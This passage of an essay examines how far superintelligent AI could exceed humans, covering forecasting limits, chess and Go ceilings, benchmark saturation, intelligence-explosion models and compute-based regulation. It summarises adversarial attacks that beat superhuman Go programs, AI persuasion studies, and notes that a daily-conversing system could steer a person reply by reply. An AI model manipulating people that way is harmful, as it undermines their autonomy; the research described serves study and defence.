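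Trying something takes time, which limits how much a mind can achieve through speed alone. Pinker made this objection to the thousandfold-faster Einstein. If a research project involves six years of thinking and four years of waiting for results, a scientist who thinks infinitely fast still needs four years, so the project goes only two and a half times as fast.

Better thinking can shorten the wait, though. If each experiment takes a year, testing 1,024 possible explanations one by one could take a thousand years, but ten experiments can be enough if each rules out half of the remaining explanations. Someone who could plan all ten in advance and had enough laboratories could run them together in a year. Some experiments, including many in AI research, can also run on a computer. A trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over 20 years is much harder to speed up, unless researchers find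 an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

### Forecasting and persuasion

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many tasks, including some important ones, have a high irreducible error because the world is partly random, and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". (Narayanan also co-wrote the Fragile Families paper.) They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed matters a lot. But they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events like elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

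Forecasters often score a probability by its squared distance from what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Suppose a set of events each have a 70% chance of happening. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who always says 70% averages 0.21. If the remaining uncertainty is pure chance, no mind can average better than 0.21. But if better information could sort the same events into some with a 95% chance and others with a 5% chance, the best possible average would fall to about 0.05. We can't tell from human scores alone which is the case.

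The most recent results don't settle it either. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models had overtaken the median member of the public. They were still about 20% behind superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, but the institute's trend line showed them catching up by mid-2027. The reply concludes that events are already falsifying Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. That seems premature, since they predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people, and models could match superforecasters without contradicting this. A better test will be whether the models keep improving after they catch up. If they stop close to the superforecasters' level, the small-headroom argument will look much stronger.

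On persuasion, the reply cites a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this is good evidence that AI can exceed human persuasiveness in debates. But people give up very little by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that existing tests required small sacrifices at most, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. The reply also points to suicides linked to long conversations with chatbots. These cases raise serious safety concerns, but they include no comparison with a human persuader, so they can't show how much more persuasive than people an AI could become.

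A better point in the reply is that human failure to predict something is weak evidence that it is unpredictable. People reached about 40% accuracy at predicting the shapes of proteins, and the AI system AlphaFold then reached about 90%. Anyone who had blamed the human score on randomness in nature would have been badly wrong. Unlike a protein, an election happens only once, and voters can change their minds the day before. But nobody has shown that elections are as unpredictable as our forecasts make them seem.

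### Steering without predicting

A mind can often control what it can't predict. Some fighter aircraft are deliberately unstable because this makes them more agile. Suppose a gust tilts one by a hundredth of a degree, and the tilt doubles every quarter of a second. Without correction, it passes ten degrees in two and a half seconds. A computer that corrects the tilt 40 times a second lets it grow by only about 7% between corrections. The computer only has to predict the aircraft's motion over the next fraction of a second, not the next minute.

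*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* makes this kind of reply to Heninger and Johnson. Its example is a double pendulum (one rod hanging from the end of another), which swings chaotically when left alone but stands upright if its support vibrates fast enough. The post also argues that if chaos prevented useful planning, people couldn't plan either. To show that chaos leaves a superintelligence little advantage over us, someone would have to show that humans have already found nearly all of the world's useful regularities, and nobody has.

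Steering works in families too. When Charles's mother noticed that his grades had fallen, she told him "no more downstairs", and his grades recovered, even though she hadn't predicted the fall. For the same reason, a low score in the Fragile Families Challenge is weak evidence of how much someone could influence a child's life by staying in touch with the family.

Another option is to choose plans that don't depend on a precise forecast. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps, keeping it away from the disks where its path is chaotic. A reader replied in the essay's LessWrong discussion that this is what control usually looks like. Under *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the same site, another reader suggested asking a superintelligence for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. An insurance company does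 this when it covers thousands of houses without knowing which will burn down. Even a small edge adds up if it can be used often. Although each bet is nearly a coin toss, someone who wins 55% of even bets will almost certainly be ahead after a thousand.

Steering also has limits. The pilot's computer can steer because it has sensors, control surfaces and time to act. A pinball player who can only launch the ball and watch can't correct its path, and even atomic precision would let them predict only about 12 bounces. Other people may also be steering in the opposite direction. Heninger and Johnson suggest that if chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate us over long periods. This is plausible for a plan fixed in advance, but a system that talks to someone every day sees each reply before choosing its next words, so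 it might only need to predict the person as far as the next reply.

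## How far machines have passed the best humans where it can be measured

Nobody knows how well the best possible forecaster would do, so it is hard to say how much better it would be than human forecasters. For a few games, computers have worked out perfect play, and we can check how close people came to it and whether machines reached it.

### Games with a known ceiling

In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. It was the hardest popular game solved until then, about a million times more complex than Connect Four according to *Checkers Is Solved* (2007). The team's program, Chinook, can no longer lose, so the best result a superintelligence could get against it is a draw, which a person who made no mistakes could also get.

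The best human players were already close to this ceiling. Marion Tinsley, the strongest of them, lost only a handful of games in more than 40 years. But they shared some errors. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes a position that masters had considered a certain win for White for 97 years, until Chinook showed in less than a second that they were wrong.

Chess is far from solved, but tables give perfect play for every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings. To build one, a program lists every possible arrangement of the pieces, marks the checkmates and works backwards. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. The program repeats this step until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, and no grandmaster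 could find them unaided. A cheap computer can play these endings perfectly by looking up the moves, so no future mind could play them better.

### Chess ratings and perfect play

For the whole game, chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which only compare players with one another. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's should score, on average,

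E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game.

In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76 per game, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The highest official rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, is rated in the 3600s. With a gap of 750 points, Carlsen would be expected to score about 1.3 points in 100 games, which means two or three draws and no wins. This estimate is rough because programs earn their ratings almost entirely against other programs. Still, programs passed the best humans around the turn of the century and have gained hundreds of points since, so the game itself was not limiting play to the human level.

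Draws compress Elo ratings near the top of the scale. If one chess program beats another in 4 games out of 100 and draws the other 96, it scores 0.52, a lead of only 14 Elo points. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, predicts for this reason that no player will ever get much past 4000. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that chess is a draw with perfect play. If they are right, a player who can always reach the draw can't lose even to a perfect opponent.

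The computer scientist Ken Regan gives a more careful argument for a similar number in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of seminar notes. Regan thinks it plausible that the best programs, with plenty of time and some randomness in their moves, could score at least 25% against any opponent by drawing half their games and losing the rest. If Stockfish 17 can do this, the formula puts a perfect player at most 191 points above it, in the 3800s. Regan considers 3500 to 4000 a reasonable range for perfect play, which would leave the best human 600 to 1,100 points short. That range depends on the 25% figure, which is an assumption.

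Regan also tried to estimate the rating of perfect play from human games by plotting players' average error per move against their ratings and extending the line to zero error. For games from late 2024, the line reached zero at 3193, hundreds of points below Stockfish's actual rating. The program that judged the moves was running in a fast mode, with a strength of only about 3100 to 3200, so it couldn't reliably measure play better than its own. The 3193 estimate therefore reflects the program's limit rather than the limit of chess.

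Perfect play might not earn the highest rating. Muller noted in *Max. possible Elo with an balanced book, error-bar ... some logical things!* that this depends on how many fallible programs are in the pool. A perfect player that picks any move that keeps the draw may beat weak opponents less often than a slightly imperfect player that sets traps.

### Handicap stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points to surround territory. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. Since then, humans have nearly always lost to programs in games without a handicap, so handicap games give a finer measure of the gap. With a two-stone handicap, the human places two stones before the program's first move.

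The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in an interview in *go lives* that this head start is worth about 18 points. He said that FineArt, a Chinese program, still wins around 90% of its casual online games against professionals who receive it.

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against the open-source program KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour, losing the first and winning the other two. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the margin in the last game as 11.5 points. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. According to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), KataGo ran on four graphics cards and could not compute during Shin's turns. Morse suspects that the organisers turned down some of the settings that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games. Two stones were therefore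 enough for the best human player to win the series, though the other terms also favoured him.

Morse thinks KataGo is within one full stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. Adding the 18 points of the handicap would put Shin roughly 30 points from perfect play, on a board with 361 points. By that measure, centuries of study had taken professionals most of the way there. But a gap of 18 points is enough to lose practically every even game.

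Nobody can check Morse's estimate, because nobody knows what perfect play is on the full board. It isn't fully known even on a 9 by 9 board. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the opening lines KataGo rated as draws stayed stable under deeper analysis, but that its evaluations of some other variations changed a lot.

Morse thinks KataGo wins because it is much better than people at judging the positions they foresee. In Morse's opinion, Shin was better at calculating ahead in all three games. But Shin might work out two lines of play that lead to completely different positions, one worth seven points and the other nine, and be unable to tell which is worth more.

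Professionals have also changed how they play. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly different parts of the board depended on one another, which they call tension. They had KataGo predict who would own each point at the end of the game, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups of stones and disputed areas changed together. Tension was fairly steady until 2007. It rose after 2008, as earlier programs improved, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before.

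Beginners' games have more tension than masters' games, so tension isn't the same as strength. Professionals also still make more errors as fights accumulate, while the programs seem not to. But earlier studies that Cerioli and colleagues cite linked learning from AI to better moves as well. This suggests professionals had settled into a style before they reached the limit of human ability. Shin, who according to 羊城晚报 spends more than ten hours a day with AI, chooses its recommended move 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%.

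### Superhuman programs that lose to odd strategies

A program can beat every professional and still have weaknesses that an amateur can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to most amateurs. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

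The attacker's main trick is getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding that ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Even when KataGo ran ten million search steps a move, the attacker won 72% of the time. Human experts learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

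| Defence | Result against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding examples of the ring attack to KataGo's training | Lost 56% of games |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then training KataGo to resist it | Lost 42% |
| Building a program with a different kind of neural network | Lost 78% |

In all three tests, the defending program ran 65,536 search steps per move. The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training, but new attackers found variations on the ring that defeated them. People can easily learn to handle all these variations.

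Morse says the obvious versions of the attack no longer work in 2026, because KataGo's developers train it on whatever positions it gets wrong. Tseng and colleagues similarly found that any one known attack is easy to defend against. This doesn't show how KataGo would do against a new attacker, and Morse believes that many other weaknesses exist.

This makes it harder to accept that KataGo is almost perfect. Morse thinks so mainly because the top programs can barely beat one another. But the ring attack works on other superhuman programs too, and most of them also learned by playing against themselves. If they all share a weakness, they will rarely lose to one another because of it. Morse's estimate also assumes a perfect opponent that doesn't exploit KataGo's particular weaknesses, and one that did could win by much more. Chinook can't have a hidden weakness like this in checkers, because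 the proof covers every reply an opponent could make.

### Tests of open-ended work

Most tasks have no table of perfect answers, so researchers rely on tests. Scores can level off because the solver has reached the limit of its ability, or because the test can't measure any higher. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 50 out of 1,000 questions. A perfect solver then scores 95%, and so does a weaker one that can answer only the other 950.

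Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported that AI models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026. Todd had predicted 32% by the end of the year. With at most six points left to gain, a flat score would reflect the limits of the test much more than those of the models. AI clearly hadn't reached its limit in mathematics, since it proved the Riemann hypothesis two months later, as Williams reported.

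Specialists in many fields wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, so no single person could answer most of them. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools.

If scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) stopped at 80%, it would be hard to know why, because specialists sometimes make mistakes and few other people can check their answers. HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, could help explain it. Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on this version. If models stopped improving on the original exam but kept improving on the refined one, the cause would probably be flaws in the original questions.

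AI is still behind people on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often judges consider an AI agent's work on real freelance projects at least as good as a human professional's. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported that the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

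People completed all of these projects, so if scores stopped rising at 41%, that would almost certainly show a limit of the AI. A plateau at 85% would be harder to interpret, because a second professional as good as the first would also lose some comparisons. The index also can't show how far AI has passed people, since work ten times better than the professional's counts the same as work that only matches it.

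The largest measured lead over people in practical work comes from medicine. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) tested Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians on simulated cases in which they could ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. A specialist in the relevant disease would probably do better than a generalist, so the lead over the best humans may be smaller.

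Nobody knows the highest possible score here either, because some case records may not contain enough information to identify the disease. Oddly, the system did no better on the cases that physicians found easier. Perhaps ambiguous records keep its score near 80% on both sets, but two scores are too few to tell. A panel of specialists could try the cases it got wrong. If they reached the right diagnosis from the same records, the information was sufficient and the system missed it. If they couldn't, the records might lack the necessary information, or the cases might be too hard for people as well.

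Much important work, such as running a company or negotiating a treaty, doesn't have even an imperfect list of correct answers. We can only compare one attempt with another, as Elo ratings do for chess players. AI systems could rise far above people on such a scale and then stop pulling ahead of one another. They might have reached the best possible performance, or they might all have the same blind spot, as the Go programs did in 2022.

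## Whether self-improvement slows before it reaches a limit

AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems. If each generation speeds up work on the next, AI could pass the best humans and get close to the limits of physics within a few years. But progress could also slow down and stop at a practical limit while most of the possible improvement is still ahead.

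### The argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good thought in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, worked out what this would require. If people built a machine slightly more intelligent than themselves, and each machine designed a more intelligent successor, the series would eventually reach a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

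The argument fails if the steps shrink too fast. Chalmers therefore relies on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine is still more intelligent than its designer, but none gets more than about 21% above the human level.

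In defence of the thesis, Chalmers argued that small differences in ability can have large effects on what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It also reflects a talent for design, which many people as intelligent as Turing didn't have.

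The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to get far beyond us. It could also be about programming ability rather than intelligence in general, provided that better programmers can build still better ones and that other abilities, such as doing science, improve along with programming. Chalmers thought the process was most likely to stop because people or machines chose not to continue it.

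### How quickly each doubling follows the last

More recent work focuses on the efficiency of AI software, which is easier to measure than intelligence. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, begin with one AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three, they need six weeks, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

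The standard model expresses this as a single number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. To double efficiency once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the time per doubling changes by a factor of

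2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 89% as long as the one before. When r is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer.

The process has to end somewhere. In an early version of its note on physical limits, Forethought estimated that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude, which is about 43 doublings. (The later figure of 12 orders of magnitude is about 40.) If the first doubling takes a month and r never changes, the time needed for all 43 depends enormously on r:

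| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 43 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | about 85,000 years |
| 1 | 100% | 43 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | about 9 months |
| 3 | 63% | less than 3 months |

At r = 0.7, AI would in practice never get near the natural limit, but it could still change a lot in the first year. Eth and Davidson calculate that software would improve about 30-fold in the first 300 days, which they consider roughly comparable to recent yearly progress from software and hardware together. This would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

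The fast cases are less realistic than they look. At r = 1.2, the 43rd doubling would take under six hours, far less time than it takes to train a large model today. Nor can r stay constant, because it must reach zero when there is nothing left to improve. If it fell in a straight line from 1.2 to zero over the 43 doublings, it would drop below 1 after about seven, when software would be roughly 140 times as efficient as at the start. Each of the remaining 36 doublings would then take longer than the one before. So an explosion may slow down well before it reaches the limit, though nobody knows how r changes along the way.

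### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody replaces the fish. The easiest fish are caught first, so later ones take longer to catch, whoever is fishing. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 drugs that US regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put far more people and money into research.

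This is good evidence that research gets harder, but it doesn't imply that r is below 1. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, for a total of roughly 21 doublings over the period. The research effort needed to sustain this grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, so capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. Eth and Davidson give similar figures of about 7 for computer hardware in general and 5 for AI chips, though they think both may be somewhat too high because factories also improved through practice and larger scale. An r of 5 would be more than enough for an explosion if chips could do all the research themselves, but better chips also require laboratories, factories and years of construction.

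Software needs no factories, so r for software matters most for a sudden explosion. Researchers estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines several estimates and finds that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grow about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of these growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, is 1.07.

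Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates, including those from the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025), and Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The table adds Epoch AI's results for two older kinds of software, which Eth and Davidson report.

| Software | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
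| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI |
| AI software, based on image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | not given | Epoch AI |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below it. The difference between 0.9 and 1.1 determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and the uncertainty in the estimates is much larger than that difference.

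A high r alone might not be enough. Tadepalli objects that the standard model treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI must also take over new kinds of research task quickly enough, or the tasks that only people can do will slow progress. The evidence for this second condition is stronger. Since 2023, the length of software task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take, has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

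Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which drew each input at random from its plausible range. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

### Whether scarce chips would stop it

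All these estimates come from years in which AI companies were buying many more chips. Researchers use chips to test ideas as well as to train the final model, so some of the progress attributed to people may be due to the extra chips. A company that can run only ten large experiments at a time will get only ten results at a time, even with a million AI researchers. Those researchers could choose experiments more carefully, but economists disagree about how much that would help.

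*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing, a measure called the elasticity of substitution. It uses data on wages, staff, chip prices and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually caps the research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An intelligence explosion would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers could produce one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

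The same data gave an estimate of 2.58 in one model and about zero in another. In the first model, companies buy computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies responded by using far more of it per researcher, so computing and researchers look easy to substitute for each other. In the second model, companies buy experiments close to the size of their largest AI system. Those systems grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even as computing got cheaper. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that researchers can't do without them.

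Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments every year. This works if small experiments are informative enough. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. But if experiments have to be close to the size of the best current system, better software doesn't let developers run more of them, because developers use the same improvements to make the best system bigger. So the disagreement is largely about whether small experiments stay informative as AI advances. The answer may differ by type of research. A new way of prompting a model can be tested with little computing, whereas the benefits of a new network design may only appear at full size.

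The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. A later estimate is that about 90% of OpenAI's development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong. Tadepalli's 49% leaves out this bottleneck. Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. They put the chance of a software explosion under those conditions at 30% to 60%.

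Training also takes time. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Training time would then delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it, but developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, leaving less for building more capable systems.

Other bottlenecks could turn an explosion into a short burst. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these already use 50% of the chip's capacity, AI can make them at most twice as fast. Similarly, if AI can eliminate the cost of half the steps in building a model but can't touch the other half, the total cost falls by half at most. Progress then depends on whatever AI is worst at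 improving. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this could be evaluation, because people may not be able to produce reliable feedback fast enough for AI to keep learning.

### What the sceptics predicted

François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was impossible. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces a summary in which Chollet holds that our environment limits what we can do more than our brains do, and that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation, so a better brain alone would achieve little. Mind Matters (2018) reported that he predicted intelligence would keep growing linearly, as progress in other sciences does.

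Eliezer Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower with almost supernatural effects on the world. Yudkowsky called this a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human. He also pointed to Go programs, which had recently improved very fast without redesigning themselves. Chollet had also relied on the no-free-lunch theorem, which, as Aaronson objected, applies only to random problems.

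Chollet was probably right that much of our intelligence is in our books, tools and institutions. But a language model learns from a large part of the written record, and people can then run thousands of copies of it. So if civilisation is what makes people intelligent, AI starts with much of the same advantage.

Thorstad makes the more modest argument that an explosion is an extraordinary claim and needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered, though he doesn't say it is impossible. Fast growth often stops. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion. Believers in an explosion have also been wrong about dates. Chalmers notes that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and that Yudkowsky in 1996 expected the singularity by 2021. *Rebooting the singularity* defends a weaker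 hypothesis than the one Thorstad attacks: that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. This doesn't require AI to become thousands of times more intelligent than people.

Thorstad also argued that exponential growth in computing had brought only linear gains in performance, such as Elo ratings in chess and Go. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because every extra 400 points of Elo multiplies the ratio of a player's score to the opponent's by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Thorstad invited supporters to name a measure that showed consistent exponential growth. The length of tasks that AI can complete is now such a measure, at least for software.

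### What had happened by late 2026

Chollet's prediction of linear progress has held up poorly on that measure and on cost. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Progress can still be called linear on some scales, such as Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which rises in a nearly straight line as computing grows exponentially. But someone who expected AI to become useful only gradually would not have predicted that costs would fall this fast.

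It now looks unlikely that today's algorithms are already close to the best achievable, though Thorstad raised that possibility. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 on its original measure, pretraining loss, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

The fall in costs is weaker evidence about r, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper, among other reasons. If better software explained all of the 13-fold yearly fall, dividing it by the growth in staff would give an r of about 3, enough for a very fast explosion. One of Tadepalli's sources removes the effect of better hardware and estimates a yearly improvement of about 3.2-fold on a test of graduate-level science.

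AI also writes most of the code at the leading companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that each engineer was adding about eight times as much code per day to their company's software in mid-2026 as in 2024. Research may have sped up by less, since the added code may be less important and experiments still take time. In surveys, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported about a fourfold gain among its staff with one of its 2026 models.

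Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to boost research for its progress to sustain itself without more chips or people. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises AI's score on Epoch AI's index by about 6.5 points. Those 6.5 points must in turn raise research effort at least 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point. They estimate the actual increase at around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which would raise effort only about 1.8-fold. By this estimate, AI is speeding up its own development but could not yet keep accelerating by itself. The 9% figure is very rough, though, and has been rising.

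The main sceptical prediction, that self-improvement will slow down without ever more chips and people, remains untested because AI companies' staff and computing have both been growing two- to threefold a year or faster. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) notes that AI agents now run research projects from the first idea to the finished paper, but that it is still unclear how well self-improving systems can make frontier AI research itself more efficient. A better test will come if money or electricity runs short and companies can no longer expand so fast. If software efficiency then keeps growing at the same rate or faster, the sceptics will lose their best argument.

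## What a set limit would measure

People who want to set a limit on AI, instead of waiting for research to slow down, need a number to write into it. Speed limits work fairly well because police can easily measure a car's speed and faster cars do more damage in a crash. But the easiest thing for outsiders to measure about an AI system is a poor guide to what it can do.

### Training compute

The laws now in force set their thresholds by training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later training as well as pretraining. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold. Developers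 are allowed to cross either threshold, but they then have extra duties, such as explaining how they manage the risks.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, has proposed legal caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. The training cap is about a thousand times the computing that Forethought attributes to 30 years of human learning. The running cap is 100,000 times the speed that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a human brain.

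Compute has advantages as a basis for rules because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will take before starting it, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. But a fixed limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. If AI becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, as Tadepalli estimated, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two and a half years. After five years, a developer who stayed under Aguirre's training cap could build a model that would take almost 10²⁹ operations to train today.

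This is already a problem for SB 53. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These include some models that advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, backslashN noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and worried that such a low figure undermines international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another reader replied that McCandlish had only spoken of "most" models, so the strongest may have used more.

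Anthropic supported SB 53 with a threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. At Tadepalli's rate, though, cutting the threshold tenfold makes up for only two and a half years of better algorithms. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

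### How perplexity works

A limit on the result of training would not weaken in this way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Perplexity falls when a model gets better at predicting the same text, whether the improvement came from more chips or a better algorithm. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, for this reason, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

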